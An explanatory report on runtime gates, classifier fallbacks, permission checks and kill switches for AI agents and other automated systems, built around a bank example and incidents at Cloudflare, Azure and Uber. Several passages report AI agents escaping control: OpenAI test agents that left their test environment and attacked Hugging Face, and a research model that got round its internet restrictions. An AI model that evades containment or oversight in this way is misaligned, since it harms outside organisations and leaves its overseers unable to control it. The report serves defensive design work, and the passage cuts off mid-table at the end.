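The gates on text are usually classifiers, models trained to recognise particular kinds of content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a system that relies heavily on them. The two are the same trained model, but Mythos 5 goes to a small number of vetted partners, while Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers. These screen for content on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, for work on building frontier AI models, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one).

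When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 in one of Anthropic's apps, the latest Claude Opus model answers instead, and the app tells the user. At release, this was Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic calls the switch "fallback". Fallback is off by default for requests sent through Anthropic's programming interface (API). Anthropic blocks a flagged API request and returns a reason, and the developer can resend it to another model or opt in to automatic fallback.

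According to Anthropic's developer guide, a blocked request still returns status code 200, which normally means success. A separate field gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. If a bank's monitoring counts only error codes, the service will look healthy while disputes go unanswered. The software vendor Hyrax (2026) notes that retry buttons and the follow-up requests after a tool call can drop the fallback setting without warning, because each builds its own request.

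A test result "with fallback" reflects two models, because the second answers whatever the classifiers divert from the first. On cybersecurity tests, Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8, since the classifiers send that work to Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, a coding benchmark, so Fable 5's result there is probably closer to a result for Opus 4.8. Even professional testers couldn't easily tell which model was answering. Anyone comparing models needs the fallback rate as well as the score.

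The rate is much lower in ordinary use. At launch, Anthropic said the classifiers flagged something in less than 5% of sessions on average, including some harmless requests. If the bank's disputes were typical sessions, that would be fewer than 50 a day. The share of individual requests flagged could be far smaller. If each session contained 20 requests and the classifiers flagged one request in 5% of sessions, they would flag 0.25% of all requests. The average is a poor guide for any one user, because a security company would see many more fallbacks than a bakery.

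The rules differ between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* sets them out for two later releases:

| Flagged content | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Higher-risk biology | No fallback; safeguards similar to those of Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 answers |
| Some work on frontier language models | No classifier for this | Opus 5 answers |
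| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked | Blocked |

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document that a customer attaches to a dispute could trigger them even if the bank's own instructions are harmless. The classifiers can also stop an answer after it has begun. Anthropic charges for some requests that it refuses before any output, to discourage coordinated attacks on the classifiers, but only in the categories with the fewest false positives. Cybersecurity isn't one of them, so people doing legitimate security work will probably see the most false positives.

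After a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Switching back may trip the gate again because the flagged text is still in the conversation. Users can turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request, so the bank's agent needs a way to hand the dispute to a person.

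### When the whole model is withdrawn

Anthropic later pulled its latest Claude models from circulation, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. The withdrawal was temporary, since Anthropic now describes the safeguards on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, as running on every request. During the withdrawal, any service built on Fable 5 needed a substitute for every request, not just the flagged ones.

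A fallback triggered by a classifier's refusal may not help if the model is gone, because the request will probably fail without one. The bank's software needs a separate rule for that failure. Another model from the same company is the easiest substitute because it uses the same interface. Opus 4.8 was also already answering the requests that Fable 5's classifiers had flagged, but those requests were unusual, so they were weak evidence of how well it would handle ordinary disputes.

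A substitute model from another company also works when the first company's whole service is down. It may need different instructions and tool descriptions, and it may decide differently. Suppose the bank's usual model refunds 30% of disputes and the substitute refunds 36% of the same ones. With 1,000 disputes a day, that is 60 extra refunds, or €10,800 if each is for €180. The bank could find this out beforehand by running the substitute in shadow mode on 50 disputes a day, which gives about 1,500 comparisons in a month. It would have to block or simulate the substitute's tool calls, or both models would issue refunds.

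The bank also needs a fallback that uses no language model. If a person takes ten minutes to handle a dispute, handling 1,000 in a day would take about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Most disputes, unlike card payments, can wait until the next day, so a smaller team could cover while the model is briefly out of service and clear the backlog later.

### Permission checks before a tool call

A permission check runs before a tool call and compares the call with rules about who may do what. It can establish whether an agent is allowed to refund a particular customer, which a classifier can't do even if it recognises dangerous text.

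The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint advice from six cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends checking identity and authorisation at a central point for every request. In one of its scenarios, a customer-support agent gets its permissions at start-up and keeps relying on them. An attacker then takes over a connected scheduling tool and uses the old "allow" decisions to reach account functions that needed a fresh check each time.

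The check must also cover who made the request. In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates has permission to change almost any file. Somebody outside the IT team asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both, although that person had no right to delete the logs. The bank's agent has a similar weakness if it can change any customer's address. Each tool call should have access only to the account of the customer whose dispute the agent is handling.

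The agencies want a person to approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse before the agent takes them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the bank's agent could prepare refunds, but a person would have to issue them. That seems sensible for a €9,000 refund but too strict for a €12 one if the bank also caps the agent's daily total.

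A check on single calls can miss a pattern. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, give the example of five consecutive transfers of $4,800 to the same account. Each looks normal, but together they may be an attempt to stay below a reporting limit. They propose allowing an action x only if

S(x) ≥ U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x) + ε.

S(x) estimates the agent's ability to act correctly. U estimates the risk from changes in the agent's behaviour, SB the risk from unequal treatment of groups of people, and RG the risk from sequences of actions that look harmless one by one. ε is a safety margin.

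Marín and Chaudhary's automatic controller may tighten the agent's limits or stop the agent, but it may never loosen the limits. They prove that the controller always has a permitted move, which is a weak guarantee because stopping the agent is always permitted. They leave empirical tests to later work, and estimating the four quantities is likely to be the difficult part. For the five transfers, a running total for each recipient would be enough and much simpler.

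### When the checker doesn't answer

Checking every call makes the agent depend on the checker. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes a design that specifies in advance what happens when the checker is too slow. An agent proposes an action, and a separate checker returns a safety score, the uncertainty of that score, and a measure of how well people or programs have audited similar cases. An enforcement layer then allows the action, blocks it, requests a revision, or sends the case for review.

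If the checker times out on a high-risk action, such as an irreversible operation, the layer fails closed and creates a priority case for review. For a low-risk action, it may fail open, but it must log the action and refer it for later review. Repeated timeouts trip a circuit breaker, which puts the system into a reduced mode.

Suppose the bank's agent makes 20 tool calls per dispute, or about 830 an hour, and one in ten is high-risk. If the checker is down for an hour and the circuit breaker doesn't trip, the agent makes about 750 low-risk calls unchecked, while the layer blocks 83 high-risk ones. Most of the unchecked calls only read data, but 750 customer records are much more sensitive than one, so the bank should also limit the number of unchecked calls. After the first 50, say, the bank could restrict the agent to drafting replies from information it already has.

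Malomgré and Simoens tested how well people can correct the checker without retraining the agent. They did not test how the system handles timeouts. In a simulated patient-message service with 15 cases, the system at first allowed 6 and referred 9 for review. After two updates to the checker, it allowed 9 and blocked 6. Because the updates targeted these same 15 cases, the test demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't predict how the system would handle new cases. Such corrections can be quick. Within two days of releasing Fable 5, Anthropic changed how the model's safeguard on AI development worked.

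### Removing one part at a time

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured what each part of a runtime gating and recovery system contributes. In their controlled study with simulated faults, an agent controls a robot arm on a mobile base. Each request goes through an admission gate and a policy check before the robot acts, and some requests also need a person's approval. An execution watcher then monitors for problems such as excessive force, and a recovery manager returns the robot to a safe state.

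The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each version, removing one part at a time:

| Version | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during execution | Violations after which the robot carried on unsafely | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.2% | 58.5% | 24.1% | 93.0% |
| Without admission gate | 50.9% | 58.4% | 24.2% | 91.2% |
| Without policy check | 56.7% | 61.1% | 21.5% | 92.2% |
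| Without execution watcher | 97.2% | 0% | 100% | 89.9% |
| Without recovery manager | 97.2% | 57.8% | 24.8% | 31.1% |
| Without human approval | 79.3% | 60.5% | 22.1% | 91.6% |

Detection fell to zero without the watcher because no other part checked the robot once it had started moving. This follows from the design, but it matters to anyone who relies on permission checks alone. Two comparison systems that only checked requests in advance blocked as many unauthorised requests as the complete system but detected no later violations. The recovery result is more informative. Without the manager, the recovery rate was 31.1%, close to the 33.4% for a robot with no safeguards in the main experiment.

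The absolute figures depend heavily on the simulation. The watcher's detection rate comes mainly from a sensitivity setting the researchers chose. At the highest setting it detected 96.4% of violations, but they don't report how many false alarms that would cause. At the normal settings it detected people entering the robot's workspace only 24.8% of the time, because most of the simulated environments ignored that signal by design. No legitimate request was blocked, which Qin and colleagues attribute to an unusually clear boundary between permitted and forbidden actions. The approvals were also simulated, so the study tests whether the gate waits for a person but not whether the person decides well.

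### What stopping an agent requires

A general kill switch has to reach every server that runs the component. Stopping an agent takes more, because it holds credentials for other systems and may have started work there. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models had taken unauthorised actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and its communication with the model.

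None of the possible steps is enough on its own:

| Step | What it stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | New decisions by that copy | Other agents it has started, and jobs it has scheduled |
| Revoke its credentials | New calls to systems that check them | Sessions that are already open, if those systems don't check again |
| Cut its network access | Contact with other machines | Work on its own machine, and jobs already handed to others |
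| Cut its access to the model | Decisions about what to do next | Ordinary programs it has already launched |
| Prevent a restart | Its return after a crash or a reboot | Copies that are still running |

For the bank, revoking credentials is probably the best first step, because it stops refunds from every copy of the agent at once. Operators can then cut off the agent's access to the model and the network, and save its memory for the investigation before ending the process, since ending it may erase that memory. If an agent is deleting files on its own machine, however, they should end its process immediately.

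Revoking credentials works only if the bank knows which ones the agent has. The NCSC's list of credentials includes API keys, access grants, login keys and open sessions. The NCSC also recommends a separate identity for each agent and credentials that expire quickly. If 50 agents share one key, revoking it to stop one agent stops all 50, so an operator will hesitate to do it.

A stopped agent may start again, because many companies run software that restarts programs after a crash, and it may treat an emergency stop as a crash. The six agencies recommend keeping a register of trusted agents and having every system reject any agent or key not on it. Once the bank removes an agent from the register, a restarted copy can run but can't do anything on those systems. Regularly comparing the register with the agents actually running also helps to find forgotten copies and the sub-agents that some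 agents create.

The bank then has to deal with what the agent has already done. If the agent was faulty for three hours, it handled about 125 disputes, which would take a person about 21 hours to review at ten minutes each. The bank can block a card again, but it may not get a refund back, and if a customer has already read a wrong message, it can only send a correction. A stop can also interrupt a task. If the agent has issued a refund but not yet closed the dispute, a colleague may refund the customer again. Giving each refund a unique number lets the payment system reject the second one.

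All of this depends on recording every tool call in a log that the agent can't alter. The agencies therefore advise against giving agents write access to logs, and want a person to review any request to delete logs.

The agencies suggest restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly, and designing it to keep some functions when others fail, so a full stop isn't always necessary. The bank could take away the refund tool and let the agent continue drafting replies for staff to check. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports earlier NCSC advice that teams should decide before deployment who can stop an agent.

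### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

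A stop control is of little use until its owner knows it is needed. Separate identities and complete logs would help an operator link a reported attack to one of its own agents. Outsiders may notice the problem first, so they also need a way to reach someone who can stop the agent. San Francisco officials struggled to reach such a person during the Waymo outage.

The incident is also a reason not to rely on a test environment's containment to stop an agent. The NCSC warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, and advises keeping the agent, its supporting systems and the model separate where possible. An operator can then cut off access to the model even if the agent has reached machines that the operator doesn't control. This should stop any agent that depends on that model for its next decision, but not programs it has already left running.

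For particularly high-risk work, the NCSC considers an isolated, disconnected environment with all the necessary tools downloaded in advance the most robust choice, according to the news site DIGIT. Tests that need live internet access can't run in such an environment, but it seems well suited to tests that could harm other organisations. If an agent changes another organisation's systems, its operator can stop further changes but can't repair the existing ones alone. The operator has to tell that organisation what the agent did, quickly enough for it to replace any exposed credentials.

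## How do gates and kill switches fail silently or get bypassed?

Gates and kill switches are software and have bugs of their own. Such bugs started two Cloudflare outages, 17 days apart, in late 2025. In the first, a bot detector failed in two ways at once, one obvious and the other almost invisible. A kill switch caused the second outage.

### Cloudflare's bot detector on 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot detector uses a learned model to score each web request. A low score means the request probably came from a bot, and website owners can write rules to block such requests. The model gets its list of input features from a file that Cloudflare rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network, because bots change their tactics quickly.

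Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces the outage to the database behind this file. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed its permissions so that users could see some tables that had been hidden from them. The query that built the feature file selected the columns of a table by the table's name without specifying a database. After the change, it also returned a second copy of the columns, which filled the file with duplicate rows.

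The software that reads the file reserves memory in advance and accepts at most 200 features. The model used about 60, so the limit must have seemed generous, but the faulty file had more than 200. (Prince also describes the file as doubling in size. Doubling 60 gives only 120, so either the file already had more rows than the model used or the increase was larger than that.)

At the time, Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that handles web requests. The new proxy had no code to deal with a file over the limit, so it crashed and visitors got an error page. The old proxy kept running, but it couldn't calculate bot scores and gave all traffic a score of zero.

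According to Cloudflare's documentation, a score of zero means the bot detector didn't evaluate the request. But a rule that blocks every request scoring below 30, for example, treats a zero as the clearest sign of a bot. Customers with rules against bots would have blocked many real visitors, although the old proxy reported no errors. At the example bank, a low fraud score means a payment looks safe. The same fault there would approve every payment that the hand-written rules didn't catch, and no customer would complain.

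The crash was much easier to notice. According to Cloudflare's timeline, customers first saw errors at 11:28, an automated test detected them at 11:31, and people started investigating a minute later. But they didn't stop the faulty files until 14:24, nearly three hours after detection.

Most of that time went on finding the cause. Engineers were updating the database gradually, so some of the five-minute runs produced a good file and others a bad one. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down by coincidence. The first visible symptom was in Workers KV, a storage service that depends on the proxy, so the team concentrated on that. At 13:05 they moved Workers KV and a login service to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage.

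By 13:37 they were confident that the bot detector's file was the trigger. They took another 47 minutes to stop the faulty files and test an old one. Most traffic was back to normal by 14:30, and everything else by 17:06. A kill switch for the bot detector could have saved much of those 47 minutes, but it wouldn't have helped during the two hours before anyone suspected the file.

The crash also affected the tools that people needed to respond to it. Most customers couldn't log in to Cloudflare's dashboard because the login page used a check that had also failed. Cloudflare's debugging systems used so much processor time on the errors that they slowed the traffic still getting through.

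### The kill switch that caused an outage

On 5 December, Cloudflare was trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. Its firewall had to inspect larger requests, so engineers began raising the size limit from 128 KB to 1 MB in stages (Cloudflare, 2025). An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. The tool wasn't needed at the time and didn't affect customers' traffic, so they turned off its rules with the firewall's kill switch, which uses a configuration system that reaches every server within seconds.

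The kill switch had worked several times before, and the engineers followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule with the action "execute", which runs a further set of rules. The switch correctly skipped that further set, but another piece of code then tried to read the missing results and failed. The bug had been there for years but did no harm until somebody switched off this type of rule.

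The outage hit customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Automated alerts came three minutes after the change, and service was back to normal after about 25 minutes.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) contrasts this with about 190 minutes in November, and argues that every reliability feature adds complexity, which can create new kinds of failure. Recovery was probably faster in December in large part because the engineers had just made a change by hand and could undo it, while in November an automatic process kept producing bad files.

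Kill switches are still worth having, but turning off an idle testing tool wasn't urgent, and doing it gradually would have limited the damage. Even an urgent stop can usually wait a few seconds. The example bank could turn off its fraud model on one of its 20 servers, check for ten seconds that payments still go through, and then turn it off on the rest. The suspect model would decide about 110 more payments in those ten seconds, but that would do much less harm than breaking every server at once.

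### Five kinds of silent failure

Cloudflare's monitoring detected both crashes within about three minutes. Failures that cause no errors can last much longer. The most common ones seem to be of five kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example at the bank | Why everything looks normal | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error treated as an answer | The model fails, and the software fills in a score of 0 | Every payment has a valid score | A separate "not scored" value, and a count of how often it occurs |
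| Stale value | The count of each card's payments today stops updating | The old counts are within the usual range | A time stamp on every value |
| Dead monitor | Chargeback reports stop arriving | The number of missed frauds falls to zero | An alarm for too few reports |
| Shared blind spot | The model and the input gate both use the same wrong amount | The two agree | A check that uses different data |
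| Missing outcome | The model declines thousands of honest customers | Declined payments produce no chargebacks | Approving a small random sample of them |

Software often replaces a missing number with zero, and the effect depends on how the next program treats zero. At Cloudflare, a score of zero indicates a bot, so visitors are blocked, while at the bank it indicates a low risk of fraud, so fraudulent payments are approved. If the bank uses a separate "not scored" value, its output gate can send those payments to the fallback instead.

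A stale value can pass every range check. Suppose the count of a card's payments that day stops updating at two, and a fraudster then tries the stolen card 40 times in an afternoon. The model scores each attempt as the card's third payment of the day.

A monitor that stops receiving data can make the model look better than usual. If chargeback reports stop and the software enters a zero for each day, the running sum in the CUSUM test described earlier falls to zero and stays there. When the bank misses an average of 49 frauds a day, a daily count below 14 is as unlikely as one above 84, so the bank should investigate both.

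Missing outcomes are harder to fix, because the bank has to approve some payments it believes are fraudulent. If the model declines 10,000 payments a day, the bank could approve one in 200 of them at random, up to, say, €50 each. That gives 50 outcomes a day, or about 1,500 a month, for at most €2,500 a day in losses. Most banks could probably afford this, but they might find it hard to explain to a customer why they approved a payment they believed was made with the customer's stolen card.

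### Two gates with a common weakness

Shared blind spots matter most when a bank relies on several gates. If two gates each miss 1% of bad requests and their misses are independent, 0.01% of bad requests (0.01 × 0.01) get past both gates.

Now suppose that a tenth of each gate's misses come from a cause that defeats both, such as an amount field that both read in the wrong unit. The joint rate becomes

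0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² = 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.11%.

Out of a million bad requests, about 1,080 would get through instead of 100. The shared cause would account for more than nine in ten of the 1,080, even though it causes only a tenth of each gate's misses.

Reliability engineers call this share the beta factor. It also changes which improvements are worth making:

| Design | Bad requests that pass every gate |
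|---|---|
| Two gates, a tenth of misses shared | 0.108% |
| A third gate with the same weakness | 0.100% |
| Two gates that each miss half as many | 0.052% |
| Two gates with half the shared portion | 0.059% |

The third gate has almost no effect. Halving the shared portion works nearly as well as making both gates twice as good, and may take much less work if it only requires giving one gate a different data source.

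A bank can estimate how much the two gates' misses overlap by sending the same 10,000 known bad requests through both. If the gates are independent, about one request should get past both. If a tenth of their misses share a cause, about 11 should.

Writing a second program protects against bugs in the first, but not against bad data that both use. On 5 December, a change triggered a bug in the Lua code of Cloudflare's old proxy, but the Rust replacement handled the same change without an error. On 18 November, both proxies read the same faulty file and failed.

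### Does every route pass through the gate?

Good gates don't help if an action can reach its target without passing through them. In the early 1970s, computer-security researchers developed the idea of a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs. It has to meet three requirements:

- The system always calls it.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

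If some programs can skip the monitor, the security of the system depends on those programs as well, and they need the same scrutiny.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) called the first requirement, that every access be checked, complete mediation. They stressed that it applies during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also sceptical of programs that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the permission may have changed since.

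Manual maintenance can bypass a gate, as happened at Microsoft on 9 October 2025. Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic for customers, has a protection system that checks configuration data before it spreads. Microsoft says the system at first blocked some incompatible data created two days earlier. Somebody then cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which bypassed the protection and let the incompatible data spread.

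On 29 October the same service failed again. According to a Microsoft statement quoted by InfoQ (2025), this time a software defect allowed deployments to skip the safety validations, so no one had to make an exception. A deployment that skips its checks may look the same from the outside as one that passes them.

Such defects are easier to notice in a design that Saltzer and Schroeder recommend, which grants access only with explicit permission rather than allowing everything that isn't forbidden. A bug in this design usually makes the system refuse something it should allow, and somebody complains. If the system instead allows everything that isn't forbidden, a bug usually lets through something it should refuse, and nobody may notice.

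The bank could apply this by having the output gate sign each decision. The signature would cover the payment's number, amount and time, and the payment system would reject any unsigned decision. A forgotten batch job that declined payments directly would then fail on its first attempt. But the payment system would also reject every decision if the gate couldn't sign, so the fallback must go through a gate that can still sign when the model is unavailable.

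Some exceptions are deliberate. Cloudflare's *Bot Management skips* lists requests that never receive a bot score, such as those to internal addresses used for web analytics and challenge pages. Scoring them would serve no purpose, and the list is public, so customers can account for it. A bank's exceptions can be riskier, like the rule mentioned earlier that allows every payment from a merchant's own call centre. If such rules covered 2% of payments, the model would be unable to block 20,000 payments a day, and fraudsters would have a reason to order by phone. Each exception should have a named owner, a maximum amount and an expiry date.

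An AI agent may also find other routes by itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they left their test environment in July 2026. The list of routes therefore has to include everything the agent could reach, not just the tools its designers meant it to use.

### Comparing actions with gate records

Any list of routes may be incomplete, so the bank should also check afterwards whether any action bypassed the gate. In this check, called reconciliation, the bank takes a record of what happened, such as the card network's list of approved and declined payments, and looks for matching entries in the gate's log.

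Suppose the network lists 1,000,000 payments for one day and the gate's log has entries for only 999,600 of them. If the other 400 all came from one batch job, the bank has found a route that bypasses the gate. A log entry without a matching payment may mean that a decision got lost on the way to the network. If an entry and its payment show different amounts, something changed the payment after the check.

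The bank has to match individual payments to entries in the gate's log, because equal totals can hide errors. If 400 of 1,000,000 payments bypassed the gate and the gate logged 400 others twice, both totals would be 1,000,000. The two records should also come from separate systems, so that one fault or one dishonest employee can't alter both.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe a related idea, compromise recording, in which a system reliably records a breach instead of preventing it. Their example is a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by damaging the cabinet, so the next user will know about the theft. They warn that this works less well in computers, where a clever attacker can erase the traces. For a payment, the card network's record and the customer's statement make the traces much harder to erase.

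Reconciliation can only find a bypass after it has happened. If the bank runs it every night, a second route can stay open for a day, which is still far better than several years. Reconciliation also can't detect a gate that approves the wrong things. On 18 November every request through Cloudflare's old proxy had a score, so matching requests to scores would have found nothing wrong. The bank should therefore also count how many payments got each result, including "not scored".

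### Safeguards that people turned off: Uber in Tempe

People often turn off safeguards because they raise false alarms or interfere with something else. Uber had done this in several ways by 18 March 2018, when one of its self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), includes a second-by-second record of what the car's software did.

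The pedestrian was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at 44 mph when its sensors detected her, 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane.

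The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then suppressed braking for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to verify the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator got no signal that it had begun.

When the delay ended, avoiding the collision still required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software was not designed to brake hard in that situation just to reduce the impact. It sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently 0.2 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at about 39 mph.

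Several other safeguards had already gone or weren't in use:

| Safeguard | What Uber had done | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo's automatic emergency braking | Disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving | The radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes couldn't prioritise between two sets of commands |
| A second operator in the car | Removed about five months earlier | A new tablet made it easier for one person to record events |
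| Cameras facing the operator | Installed them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos | None given |

Volvo simulated the crash with its own braking system active. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on during tests, so the conflict between the two could have been solved earlier.

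That left the operator, who was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. The agency estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. An alert at the start of the one-second delay would probably have come too late, because she looked up at about that moment anyway.

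Uber had a practical reason for most of these decisions, and the one-second delay might have been reasonable if Volvo's braking had still been active. But all of the decisions relied on the operator to make up for the missing safeguards. The NTSB cites research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for failures and get worse as the system becomes more reliable. Hardly any of the car's several apparent layers of protection could work once the operator stopped watching.

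A bank can make the same mistake by muting a noisy alarm in March and removing a reviewer in June, if nobody considers the two decisions together. It should keep one list of every safeguard that is off and require anyone who wants to turn off another to read it first. A muted alarm should turn back on automatically after a day or so unless somebody renews the mute.

### Attacks that force the fallback

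An attacker can sometimes gain more by triggering a safeguard than by bypassing it. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) tested a drone with a complex controller and a simple safety controller. In one test, the researchers sent a flood of data over the channel between the complex controller and the rest of the system. The drone flew in widening circles until a monitor detected the error and switched to the safety controller, which steadied it. In another test, they shut down the complex controller mid-flight, and the monitor switched to the safety controller when commands stopped arriving.

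The safeguard worked, in that the drone recovered both times, but the attacker chose when the drone lost its more capable controller. This may not matter much if the drone only has to stay in the air. But the bank's fallback rules miss 120 frauds a day, compared with 49 for the model, so an attacker who forced the fallback would make a stolen card almost two and a half times as likely to work.

Suppose the bank disables its model whenever the median of the last 100 payments falls to a hundredth of its usual value, which would catch the switch from cents to euros. The bank gets about 12 payments a second, so fraudsters who sent slightly more than that, at about a euro each, would make up most of the last 100 payments and trip the check within seconds. Criminals already test stolen card numbers with automated tiny purchases, so this could happen by accident.

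The bank could make the attack harder by counting at most five of the last 100 payments from any one shop, or by turning off the model only for shops with unusual payment amounts. It could also lower spending limits while the model is off, so that the fallback is no more attractive to fraudsters than the model.

A safeguard that stops everything gives an attacker even more power. *Detection and Mitigation of Classes of Attacks in Supervisory Control Systems* (2018) studies industrial systems that enter a safe mode when a detector reports an attack. In safe mode, the supervisor disables every event it can control. The paper works out when this is enough to keep the plant out of unsafe states. But anyone who can trigger a false report can also halt the plant.

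An attacker may also try to overload the safeguard so that it reacts too late. *BALLAST* (2026) describes a defence for industrial networks that keeps changing the addresses an intruder sees. More than 10,000 messages a second can overwhelm its controller and delay those changes. *BALLAST* therefore limits each source to 1,000 messages a second and temporarily blocks sources that keep exceeding the limit. This stops a single source from overwhelming the controller, but a dozen sources just below the limit still could, so the controller would also need a limit on total messages.

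*BALLAST* also counts suspicious probes and blocks a source for five minutes if it sends more than ten in a minute. This slows a patient attacker but doesn't stop them, because they can change address after each block. The bank would have the same problem with fraudsters who switch between shops and cards. It should record what caused each trip and compare that with the frauds that follow. If the model trips three times in a month, and each time a run of large purchases on stolen cards starts within minutes, somebody has probably learned how to trip it.

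## How can one know that a gate or kill switch will work when needed?

A broken kill switch has no visible effect until somebody needs it, unlike a broken fraud model, whose bad decisions somebody may notice. OpenAI had this problem in September 2026, when a research model in training got round its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the monitoring system detected this and a reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected. That caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

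### How long can a switch stay broken?

Industrial safety engineers have a formula for the probability that a safety device will fail when needed. *Calculation of PFD using RBD* (Lundteigen and Rausand) gives the example of a valve that is meant to close when a storage tank is about to overfill. If the valve jams open, nobody knows until the tank overfills or somebody tests the valve.

Let λ be the rate of such hidden failures and τ the time between tests. If failures occur at random, the chance that the switch still works at time t after a successful test is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the interval and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of time during which the switch is broken:

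U = 1 − (1/τ) ∫₀^τ e^(−λt) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ).

When λτ is small, this is close to λτ/2, because a failure begins on average about halfway between two tests. For a gate with 0.5 hidden failures a year, or one every two years, the results are:

| Test interval | Share of time broken | Days a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 21% | 78 |
| Three months | 6% | 22 |
| One month | 2.1% | 7.5 |
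| One week | 0.5% | 1.7 |

If a yearly test finds the gate broken, it has been broken for about six and a half months on average.

The formula assumes that repairs take no time. If a repair takes a week and the model keeps deciding on payments meanwhile, the bank has no working gate for about another 1% of the time, twice the share that weekly tests leave. Taking the model out of service until the gate works again avoids this.

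The formula also assumes that a test reveals every fault. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call this too optimistic for many applications, because a realistic test can be impractical or even dangerous. Suppose the bank's weekly test reveals 80% of faults and only a yearly drill reveals the rest. The gate is then broken about 5% of the time, ten times the figure in the table, and nearly all of that comes from faults the weekly test misses. Cloudflare's kill switch had this weakness in December 2025. It had worked several times before, but it had never been used on the type of rule that made it fail.

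Unlike a valve, which may jam at random, software mostly breaks when somebody changes it, so the bank should also test the switch after any change to the gate, the operators' credentials or the list of servers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes US government guidance from October 2026 that recommends a similar check after an incident. Operators should confirm that the monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting AI agents.

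Tests also need to be much more frequent than emergencies. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, gives the rule that the rate of real demands multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1. If the bank needs its kill switch twice a year, weekly tests give a product of 0.04. Yearly tests give 2, which means an emergency will often be the first thing to reveal a fault.

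Some designs make failures visible without a test. After the September incident, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a service that has to authorise each research job's requests for model output. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, if Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it recovers, though OpenAI was still extending this rule beyond its frontier models. Staff would notice such a breakdown at once. But ordinary work only shows that the service can approve requests. To test whether it can also block them, an operator could keep a dummy job on the stopped list and request output for it every minute.

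### Four kinds of test

| Test | What success shows | What it can miss | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
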